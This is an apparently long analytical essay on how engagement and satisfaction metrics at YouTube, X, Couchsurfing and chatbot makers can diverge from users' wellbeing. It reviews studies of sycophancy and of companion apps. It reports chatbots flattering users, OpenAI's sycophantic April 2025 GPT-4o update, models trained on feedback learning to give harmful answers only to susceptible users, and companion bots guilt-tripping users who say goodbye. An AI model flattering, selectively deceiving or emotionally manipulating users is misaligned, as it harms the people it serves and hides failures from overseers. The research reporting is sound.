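The full system also has secondary objectives, which Wu and colleagues do not name. It maximizes satisfaction only while its scores remain sufficiently correlated with each of them. If one is watch time or revenue, that objective could still limit how much satisfaction counts, and outsiders would have no way to know.

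In live tests, one improvement to the system raised the overall measure by 0.66%, with a 95% range from 0.60% to 0.72%. The estimate is precise, but the measure is similar to the one the system learns to increase, and the paper reports no separate check on viewers' wellbeing. The tests also lasted only weeks. The effect of demoting "trashy" videos changed sign between three weeks and three months, so a short test of "long-term" satisfaction could miss a similar reversal.

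YouTube doesn't rely on satisfaction alone. Goodrow told creators that satisfaction was the most important consideration "after responsibility", according to Tubefilter (2021). Someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, so YouTube uses human evaluators' judgments of accuracy and potential harm to demote such videos, however highly viewers rate them.

### Satisfaction in the ranking, time in the goals

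It is harder to tell how much satisfaction counted in YouTube's goals beyond ranking videos. According to the 2017 report in Arab News, the company's chief goal was still to maximize viewing time, months after it had begun using survey answers in its recommendations. Two years later, Bergen and Shaw reported that YouTube had a new internal metric called "quality watch time" but hadn't yet decided how it worked. The definition mattered because YouTube used such metrics to help decide how to pay its staff and build its software.

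Documents from lawsuits against YouTube give some independent evidence. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk 2* (2026) reports that strategy papers from 2019 included a goal to "increase habitual users". According to the same papers, 13% of people aged 13 to 24 reported regret about their YouTube use, and 30% said it had cut into their sleep.

Those figures date from about three years after YouTube began measuring satisfaction, but they don't show that the measure had failed, because regret may have been more common before. A single survey can't show a trend, and the published extract has no comparison with a holdout. The survey does show that YouTube could ask about regret directly. The company's 2025 risk assessment for European regulators contains no comparable figures.

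In February 2026 Goodrow testified at a trial in Los Angeles over whether Meta and YouTube had harmed a young user. "YouTube is not designed to maximise time," he told the jury, according to The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026). The plaintiff's lawyer showed him company documents that made engagement a priority. His testimony and the documents could both be accurate if they describe different years, or if the ranking optimized satisfaction while managers were still judged on time spent.

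### X and "unregretted user-seconds"

In January 2025 Musk wrote that X's goal was to maximize unregretted user-seconds, and complained that too much negative content was increasing the time people spent there but not their unregretted time. The goal is sensible because some of the time people spend on a feed is worth nothing to them, and a plain count of hours includes that time.

X appears never to have defined the measure. There is no known survey question for identifying a regretted second, no published count of them, and no test of the measure against anything else.

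The ranking formula that Twitter released in 2023 added up ten predicted actions but did not include regret. It weighted the chance that someone would open a conversation and stay for two minutes 20 times as heavily as the chance of a like, whether or not the person was glad to have stayed. The weights X published in August 2026 come closer to measuring regret because they penalize reports and taps on "not interested". But these are complaints about particular posts and, like other answers about single items, can miss regret about a whole evening.

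The chart that Musk posted in October 2026 showed "daily user active seconds" and did not subtract time that users regretted. X may have an internal measure that it has never described. But on the public evidence, there is no proxy whose decline anyone could study, so the slogan can't be an example of Goodhart's law or a counterexample to it.

Even if X measured unregretted minutes well, the metric would have the same weakness as valued watchtime. If a user spends an hour on X and regrets half of it, the visit adds 30 unregretted minutes to the total, while a 25-minute visit with no regrets adds 25. A company that maximized the total would prefer the hour-long visit, although many users would prefer the shorter one.

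### Couchsurfing: time on the site as a cost

Joe Edelman, who developed metrics at Couchsurfing before he worked with Tristan Harris on Time Well Spent, has described a measure that treats time differently:

net good hours = hours together that people judged good − hours spent on the site

Harris used the example in a 2014 talk, *How Better Tech Could Protect Us from Distraction*. By his account, the company used the length of a visit to estimate how many hours the guest and host had spent together, and afterwards asked both how positive the experience had been. It then subtracted the time people had spent on the website, because searching for a host was a burden on them.

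Suppose 100 people each spend two hours looking for a host. Ten find one, and each visit produces 12 good hours. The net is 120 − 200 = −80 good hours, so members spent more time searching than they gained from the visits. A satisfaction survey of the ten who travelled would show excellent results, and an engagement metric would record 200 hours of use. If a better search page cut the average search to half an hour, engagement would fall by three quarters and net good hours would rise to 70.

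YouTube and X can increase valued or unregretted time by keeping people on the site longer. At Couchsurfing, more time on the site lowered the score unless it led to enough extra good time elsewhere. People also got the benefit outside the company's control, in somebody's kitchen or on a walk around town, and two people could report on the same visit.

The formula also has problems. A guest may give a dull host a good rating out of politeness, or for fear of a bad one in return. As Harris describes it, a frightening night neither adds nor subtracts good hours, so a site could score well while a few members came to serious harm. The formula is meant to count only good hours that would not have existed without Couchsurfing, but it also counts a pleasant evening that replaced an equally pleasant one with old friends. And a company that optimized for it could encourage long stays, even if the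 third day was worse than the first.

It is also hard to transfer to other companies. Couchsurfing arranged visits with a beginning and an end, and could ask about them. A video site would have to find out whether a cooking lesson led to a good dinner. (Edelman's later work on meaning takes up this broader problem.)

The evidence that the measure worked comes from Edelman and from Harris, who was campaigning for measures of this kind. Neither the measure's values over time nor any comparison of them with members' wellbeing seems to be public. Couchsurfing became a for-profit company in 2011 and raised venture capital, and it isn't clear from public accounts whether the measure still guided decisions afterwards.

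### What a company's own account can establish

Company accounts are good evidence that a measure existed and that engineers used it. They are also fairly credible when companies admit a downside. YouTube had little reason to invent a 20% fall in views, and there is no particular reason to doubt the 0.66% figure in the ranking paper.

Companies' own accounts are weak evidence that a measure still tracks what it stands for. In its account, YouTube explains what was wrong with clicks when it introduces watch time, and what was wrong with watch time when it introduces surveys. It reports no comparable weakness in its newest measure, predicted survey answers. That may be because the measure works, or because companies rarely criticize a measure they are still using.

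An outsider can therefore learn very little from a company's silence. Suppose someone thinks a satisfaction measure has a 50% chance of working, and that a company would disclose a failure 10% of the time. If they hear of no failure, their estimate should rise only to about 53%. If companies disclosed half of their failures, it would rise to 67%.

A company may also have nothing to disclose because it hasn't done the research. Snap told European regulators that over 90% of Snapchat's community feel happy, connected and comfortable while using the app. But the Knight-Georgetown Institute found testimony from Snap's head of user research that her team had never studied mental health. At YouTube, internal teams wrote in 2025 that they "don't know if" features such as break reminders work. Like Facebook's leaked papers, these documents were selected by the company's opponents, so they can't show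 how often such research was missing, but they do show that important questions went unanswered at companies that were publicly describing how they protected their users.

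## Thumbs-up ratings as a measure of what helps chatbot users

Chatbot companies ask users an even shorter question than YouTube does. ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for its answers, which users can click or ignore. Each click rates a single answer, much like a star rating for a video. A feed chooses among existing posts, but a chatbot company can change the answers themselves by training on the clicks.

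### From a click to a trained answer

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes three training stages that most language model developers now use. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers to instructions. In preference alignment, developers adjust it using judgments about which answers are better.

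Many developers use these judgments to build a reward model, a second model that predicts approval. Raters compare two answers to the same question, and engineers fit a score r so that

chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If a reward model gives two answers equal scores, people comparing them should prefer each one half the time. They should prefer an answer that scores one point higher 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher 88% of the time. A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so a reward model trained on these clicks can predict the probability of a thumbs-up. It can then score millions of answers that nobody has rated, as a feed's survey model does with posts.

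Engineers next train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In one common method, the chatbot writes several answers to the same question, and training makes each of them more or less likely according to

(its score − the group's average score) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose the reward model gives four answers a 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% chance of a thumbs-up. The formula gives 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so training moves the chatbot towards the first answer and away from the last. If the chances were 62%, 61%, 60% and 59%, the formula would give exactly the same four numbers. Under this method, a slight preference for flattery can therefore change a chatbot about as much as a strong one, as long as the reward model detects it consistently. (Another method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains on the pairs of answers.)

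### Why people approve of answers that do not help them

Like a survey answer in a feed, a rating comes too early to reflect later regret. Someone who asks whether to leave a job and open a café may give a thumbs-up to an enthusiastic yes, and that rating won't change if their savings run out nine months later. A rating also reflects only one person's view. When a man asks whether he was right to stop speaking to his sister, only he can rate the answer. And people can't mark down errors they don't notice, which matters most when they know little about the subject, such as a medicine.

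In most conversations, users probably approve of answers that help them, since a correct recipe or working code pleases the person who asked for it. But when the helpful answer is unwelcome, a chatbot can instead gain approval through sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating the user more than is warranted.

### OpenAI's April 2025 update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admitted that the new version flattered users and was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

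Before the release, OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward signal. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI also said the clicks were often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

An invented example shows how thumbs-up clicks, though a useful signal, could teach a chatbot to flatter. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the clicks score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and the clicks 0.2, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, even though neither signal has become less accurate.

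According to *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update*, the company thought that its changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data might together have made ChatGPT more sycophantic.

OpenAI's checks before release gave conflicting results. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the standard evaluations missed the problem and that OpenAI had asked testers to look at tone and style but had not mentioned sycophancy to them. Some testers still felt the model was slightly "off". But users responded well in randomized A/B tests, and the company released it. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

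The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. In the newspaper's account, relayed by The Decoder, daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. A version that staff called "HH" won the A/B tests because its users came back more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH, found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results.

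The two accounts of the tests emphasize different results, and the published extracts do not show which carried more weight in OpenAI's decision to launch the update. If OpenAI launched it because users rated it highly, the company trusted a poor measure of benefit. If the reason was that users returned more often, a business goal may have overridden the warning, although managers could also have taken return visits as a sign that the chatbot was useful.

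The thumbs-up clicks used in the April update can't explain all of the trouble, because some of it began earlier. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the Times article, reports that in March OpenAI's leaders were already receiving puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, some users protested, partly because they found its less agreeable successor cold. Fortune (2026) estimates from OpenAI's figures that about 100,000 people, or 0.1% of users, still used the old model every day. Their continued use shows that they valued the model, but it doesn't show whether the model was good for them.

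### Training on simulated ratings

OpenAI's experience doesn't show the effect of ratings alone, because the company changed several things at once. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) isolated that effect in a laboratory setting by training language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom would reward harmful answers. The models learned to give harmful answers to those users and behave acceptably with everyone else, even when only 2% of users were susceptible.

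This kind of failure would be very hard to notice. If a chatbot gave harmful answers in 90% of its conversations with the susceptible 2% of users, 1.8% of all conversations would be affected. A tester who did not seem susceptible might never see a harmful answer, however many questions they asked. Average ratings would look excellent, because the harmed users are among those clicking thumbs-up.

The experiment shows that a chatbot can learn during training to identify people who reward harmful answers, if such people exist, without anyone intending it. It can't show how many real people would reward such answers, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond.

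### What agreeable answers do to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied real people instead. They first compared 11 models with human advice-givers and reported that the models affirmed users' actions 50% more than the humans did. The journal version, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), reports a figure of 49% and adds a third experiment.

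The 49% seems to be a difference in percentage points. On general advice questions, humans endorsed the asker's actions 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum's community had blamed the writer, so the community's own rate was 0%. In a set of statements about lying, irresponsibility and other harmful behaviour, they endorsed 47% of the actions. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49, and a relative increase over the Reddit community's 0% can't be calculated.

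The advice figure counts only answers that clearly took a side (885 of 3,027 for a typical model), although Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted the other answers in various ways. The Reddit figure is harder to interpret because the models had to choose between two verdicts on posts whose writers were all at fault, so a model that chose at random would have scored 50%. A better test, from another benchmark by Cheng's group, retells a dispute from the other person's side and checks whether the model absolves both people.

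The experiments on people provide stronger evidence. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a dilemma adapted from the forum and read an answer that either supported or criticized them. In another, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The table compares the supportive version with the critical one.

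| Outcome | Imagined dilemma | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Trust in the chatbot's ability | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Trust in its morals | 6% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

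Of the people who had read criticism, 75% apologized or admitted fault in their messages to the other person in the dispute, compared with 50% of those who had read support.

A company that looked only at quality ratings and expected return visits would have chosen the supportive version and made people less willing to repair their relationships. In these conversations, the less helpful version got higher ratings before anyone trained on them. This suggests that ratings were already a poor proxy for helpfulness in this kind of conversation, more than that optimization had made them worse.

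The comparison has no neutral chatbot, because the researchers found that people often took neutral answers as support. Some of the difference may therefore be due to criticism making people more apologetic than they would have been on their own. People may also have rated the critical version lower for condemning them outright rather than for being candid, so tactful disagreement might have earned better ratings. In the chats about real conflicts, the researchers chose ambiguous cases, so some participants may have had nothing to apologize for.

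Two other results are relevant to possible remedies. In the experiment with 801 other participants, telling people that an answer came from an AI made them trust it less, but the answer influenced their judgment just as much. Changing the tone from neutral to friendly while keeping the content the same also made no difference to participants' judgments about the conflict.

### Training for warmth

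A friendlier tone may also change the content of a chatbot's answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took real chatbot conversations and had the answers rewritten to sound warmer in a way meant to preserve their content. They fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten answers and tested them on factual questions, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

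The original models gave wrong answers 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task. Training for warmth added 7.4 percentage points on average, from 4.9 points on general knowledge to 8.6 on medical questions. (The paper's abstract gives a larger range of 10 to 30 points, which doesn't match these averages.) The gap between warm and original models depended on what else the user wrote:

| What the user's message included | Extra errors by warm models |
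|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| Admiration or deference towards the chatbot | 5.2 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11 points |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

The warm models did worst in some of the situations where a lonely or worried person might use them. Most still scored about as well as the original models on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a company relying on those tests would have missed the problem.

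Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals', so fine-tuning in general is unlikely to have caused the warm models' added errors. A weakness of the study is that its definition of warmth included validating language along with empathy and informality. A model trained to write "you're right to feel that way" more often may also write "you're right" more often when the user is wrong. Training for kindness without extra validation might reduce accuracy less.

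Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained language models to be warmer by having them imitate examples, and the models became more sycophantic. In an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, they point out that the trade-off between warmth and reliability appeared without explicit feedback, such as ratings, or preference optimization.

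### Does sycophancy begin with ratings?

Researchers have usually blamed preference alignment for sycophancy, partly because earlier work by Mrinank Sharma and others found that people and reward models often prefer a well-written sycophantic answer. Yang and colleagues tested this explanation on three small families of models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers have released copies from each stage of training. They measured sycophancy in three ways:

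- how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user pushed back;
- how often it agreed with an opinion the user had stated, where 50% would be neutral;
- how often it validated users, avoided direct guidance or accepted their assumptions when giving personal advice.

Averaging their results across the three families gives these rates:

| Measure | After pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference alignment | Final model |
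|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up correct answers | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Agreeing with opinions | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Sycophantic personal advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Preference alignment raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, and left it unchanged or lowered it in the other five. Across all nine, sycophancy rose by an average of about 0.3 points. Supervised fine-tuning had much larger effects on sycophancy about opinions and personal advice. The largest later rise was in OLMo 3, whose agreement with opinions increased by 11.7 points during a final stage that rewards verifiably correct answers and uses no human preferences.

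Yang and colleagues then looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They recorded a model's internal activity when it chose the answer that agreed with a user and when it chose the other answer, and used the average difference as a "direction" for sycophancy. To test the direction, they added it to the models' activity while the models generated text. On a 100-point scale, sycophancy rose from 23 to 49.5 in SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 in Tülu 3, but hardly changed in OLMo 3.

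Yang and colleagues could then measure how strongly each set of training examples activated the direction. Preference data and fine-tuning data activated it about equally per example, but fine-tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples. The four sets that activated it most strongly in each family were all fine-tuning data, often role-play with named characters and words such as "glad" and "pleased". This evidence is suggestive at best, because they did not remove those sets and retrain the models.

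In all three families, however, the answers that preference data marked as better scored higher for sycophancy than the rejected ones. Models that had already gone through preference alignment also wrote a good part of the fine-tuning examples. If those models had learned to flatter from ratings, the new models could have learned it by imitating them, and the effect of the ratings would appear under fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

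### How strongly raters prefer agreement

A second group, mostly at Meta, examined the ratings themselves in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026). They argue that agreeing with a user is sycophantic only when the user's claim calls for correction. They used a language model to label how valid each user's claim was and how far the answer agreed with it. The model's labels matched the majority of human judges 92% of the time on a test set of 299 examples.

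They applied it to three public datasets. In HH-RLHF, paid workers judged answers as if they had asked the questions. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to an open website chose between two answers to their own questions. In Community Alignment, people from five countries picked from four answers.

| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less | Gap when the user made an invalid moral claim |
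|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

The last column shows the share of preferred answers that agreed more with the user minus the share that agreed less. Overall, raters preferred agreement only slightly, and often when the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple explanation that people teach chatbots to flatter them.

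But of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena is probably the closest to thumbs-up clicks, since its voters judge answers to their own questions. Its voters also had by far the strongest preference for answers that agree with invalid moral claims, and their preference for agreement was about twice as strong on high-stakes questions (16.3 points) as on low-stakes ones (7.8 points). A company could therefore find that ratings track helpfulness quite well on average and still train a chatbot to approve of bad behaviour. As Bhattacharjee and colleagues note, the training could also teach the chatbot that agreement earns approval in general, even if raters rewarded agreement mainly because the users were right. That would be a causal effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, because agreement accompanied good answers in the data but didn't make them good.

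A weak preference can also add up during training. When one answer in HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena agreed with the user more than the other, raters chose it about 59% of the time. If nothing else distinguished the answers, a reward model would learn to score the more agreeable one about 0.36 points higher, and training would favor agreement on every question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited the ratings but did not train a model on them, so their results don't show how much more agreeable a model would become.

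They did test something similar with an AI judge in place of human raters. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, a language model wrote one set of grading rules that favoured the value and another that favoured its opposite. One rule for social harmony was to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small model with each set. The paired models' rates of inappropriate agreement differed by 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000, when the experiment ended.

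The gap was small but still growing, and the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to produce it. With 20 values chosen at random, the effects went in both directions. A well-intentioned grading rule can therefore encourage sycophancy, but it doesn't always.

Personal information had a larger effect than any of this training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 finished models a short profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. OpenAI had named memory as one of the changes behind its April update, and this result makes that part of its explanation more plausible. But the profiles and questions were synthetic, so the figures don't show how often personalized chatbots flatter real users.

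### What remains of the case against ratings

Both papers weaken the claim that chatbots are sycophantic because people rewarded them for it. If most of the sycophancy comes from example answers, then most of it isn't a Goodhart failure of thumbs-up ratings. In that case, a company that fixed its ratings would still have a sycophantic chatbot unless it also changed the examples.

Neither paper tests the narrower claim that training on live users' clicks can make a particular chatbot worse. Yang and colleagues studied models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, whose developers used prepared sets of preferences. Two of the three families went through direct preference optimization, which learns from a fixed set of pairs. A company that keeps training a chatbot against a reward model optimizes the measure harder, and true quality fell under that kind of optimization in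 the earlier experiments with learned scores. Such training could still raise the models' scores further, even though they were already high before preference alignment.

The April update is still the best real example of that increase, and it meets some of the conditions for a Goodhart failure. OpenAI optimized for the ratings by including them in the reward signal. It says they had often been a useful sign of quality before then, but it has published no figures on how well they tracked benefit to users. Testers' doubts and users' complaints independently suggested that the new version was worse, but neither included a measured comparison of users' wellbeing. OpenAI could separate the causes better than outsiders could. It could train two versions that differ only in whether they use the ratings, randomly assign users to them, and ask those users some weeks later how the advice they took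 had turned out.

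## Retention and wellbeing in AI companions

Companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI offer friendship, romance or emotional support instead of help with tasks. Most of their makers earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so they gain when users keep coming back. People may return to a companion, as they may to a feed, because it helps them or merely out of habit, but they may also return because they are attached to it. Several trials have measured use or attachment separately from wellbeing.

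### Training a chatbot for retention

An early public example of training for retention comes from Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started with a small language model fine-tuned on novels, because fine-tuning on ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland. They then trained a reward model on users' past conversations. One version predicted whether the user would keep talking, another whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a different one, and a third whether both would happen. The chatbot generated four replies to each message, and the app showed the one the reward model scored highest.

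The researchers gave each version to a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared the results with a chatbot that had no reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the best version would raise that to about 13%.

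Irvine and colleagues found that the version that lengthened conversations most raised retention least, although they had assumed that captivated users would both talk longer and return more often. Conversation length was therefore a limited proxy even for the company's own business goal. Star ratings were even less useful. Users gave the top mark to 84% of the replies they rated, and a reward model trained to predict that mark did not measurably lengthen conversations.

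Irvine and colleagues did not measure wellbeing. They argue that a chatbot for casual conversation is meant to be engaging and entertaining. Retention may be a good enough measure for that purpose, since few people expect entertainment to improve their lives, but it is a weaker measure for an app that promises to relieve loneliness.

Chai's method was also a mild form of optimization. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of four replies averages about 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.67 for posts in the top 1%. Irvine and colleagues described the method as a first step towards training the chatbot itself to raise the score, which could optimize for the score much more strongly.

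### Relief after a conversation

There is good evidence that people can feel better after talking to a companion. In one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), led by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, people rated their loneliness before and after a 15-minute activity.

| Activity | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 | Fell by 0.25 SD |
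| Talking to another participant | 38.4 | 31.3 | Fell by 0.24 SD |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 | Not significant |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 | Rose by 0.15 SD |

Each group had only 37 to 58 people, and the human partners were strangers. The result suggests that a chatbot can match a short chat with a stranger, which is a much lower standard than an evening with a friend.

In a second, week-long experiment, the 314 people who completed the chatbot condition talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day, while 362 others only answered a daily question about loneliness. The chatbot users' loneliness averaged 36.6 before a session and 30.7 after it, a drop of 0.20 SD, and it fell after the session on all seven days. People who sent more messages had slightly larger drops, by about 0.8 points for every ten messages. This is some support for using engagement as a measure, although people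 in a talkative mood may be easier to cheer up.

The relief did not clearly build up from one day to the next. Loneliness fell by about 0.9 points a day among the chatbot users, but by about 1.4 points a day among people who had no chatbot. Answering the same questions every day may have been enough to cause the decline.

Someone who feels six points less lonely each evening after using an AI companion, but just as lonely again the next afternoon, has a sensible reason to return. That relief may be worth a great deal to a person who is housebound or recently bereaved. Retention would then track how good users feel fairly well, but it would not show whether they were forming relationships that left them less lonely the next day.

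### Heavy users in a four-week trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

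In Fang and colleagues' chatbot study, loneliness fell slightly on average (a regression coefficient of −0.02 on a scale from 1 to 4), and participants spent slightly less time with other people (−0.02 on a scale from 0 to 5). The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and saw less of other people at the end of the trial, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. They were also more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and had more signs of compulsive use. The association was strongest for dependence, with a coefficient of 0.10 compared with 0.03 for loneliness. A company that used daily use to judge which people in this group it was helping most would have been wrong.

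However, the trial can't show that heavy use caused the loneliness, because people chose how long to talk. A person whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and turned to ChatGPT more often as a result.

The randomized comparison between text and voice had more favourable results. People with the expressive voice used the chatbot most, for 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. At the same level of use, they were less lonely and less dependent than the text users, though this advantage shrank among people who talked for longer. So the version people used most was not the worst for them. Adjusting for time weakens this evidence, because the voice itself affected how long people talked.

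### Attachment without a gain in health

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship, then measured users' attachment and health. They found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to relationship-seeking, as Yang and colleagues had done for sycophancy. They added or subtracted this direction to make five versions of the chatbot, from cold and formal (−1) to very warm (+1). The warmer versions joked, expressed simulated feelings and claimed to have lived experiences.

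They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to the five versions and asked them to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones. The first five outcomes are on 100-point scales.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points |
| How helpful it was | No detectable difference |
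| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health (depression, anxiety, general wellbeing) | 0.00 SD (95% range −0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health (loneliness, social connection) | +0.04 SD (95% range −0.02 to 0.10) |

The warmer versions of the chatbot made people more attached to it and more eager to have an AI companion, but did not improve their emotional health. The estimated range for the effect on emotional health is narrow enough to make a large average benefit or harm unlikely. A small benefit to social health remains possible.

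The topic of conversation had a similar effect. People assigned to discuss personal matters relied on the chatbot more than people assigned to discuss British politics (by 8.6 points) and intended more strongly to seek AI companionship (by 7.5 points). Yet their emotional health at the end was slightly worse than that of the politics group, by 0.06 SD. A non-randomized comparison with people who had talked to the chatbot only once suggests that the political conversations had helped a little and the personal ones had made no difference.

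The appeal of the warmer versions also faded. People rated them 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. A company that relied on first-session ratings would have overestimated how much people would like a warm chatbot a month later. Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the same period, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access.

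About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", a distinction psychologists also use for addiction. Relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot led to about one additional such case for every 23 users, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also personal. The category describes trends in questionnaire answers and is not a diagnosis of dependence.

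These results resemble a causal Goodhart effect, because a change in design increased the signs that people would return without improving their health. But the trial fixed how often people talked, so it measured whether they wanted more companionship, not whether they returned. In one test of behaviour, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end. About 44% did, but the relationship-seeking versions as a group did not produce significantly more goodbyes than the colder ones. Both groups used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether a warm companion is better than none.

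### Replies that keep people from leaving

A chatbot that delays a user who has said goodbye raises engagement against the user's explicit wish to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, checked how often this happens in six popular apps. They used GPT-4o to write the user's side of 1,200 short conversations, ended each with a farewell, and classified the chatbot's reply by hand. They counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something they would miss or ignored the goodbye.

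Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness companion run by a public benefit corporation, and none of its 200 replies were manipulative.

De Freitas and colleagues link the difference to what the companies are trying to achieve. That is plausible, but Flourish is only one app, and the audit can't show why a chatbot produced a given reply. The clinging goodbyes may have come from training for retention, or the models may have imitated possessive characters from fiction. Chai had published its retention training two years earlier, yet it had the lowest share of the five.

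The researchers then tested the effect of such replies. In one experiment, 1,161 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies from the audit. In another, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from an imaginary app and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using it. The table shows the results for three of the five replies.

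| Reply to the farewell | Time people stayed afterwards | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 46 |
| A hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 43 |
| A plea that it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 70 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 74 |

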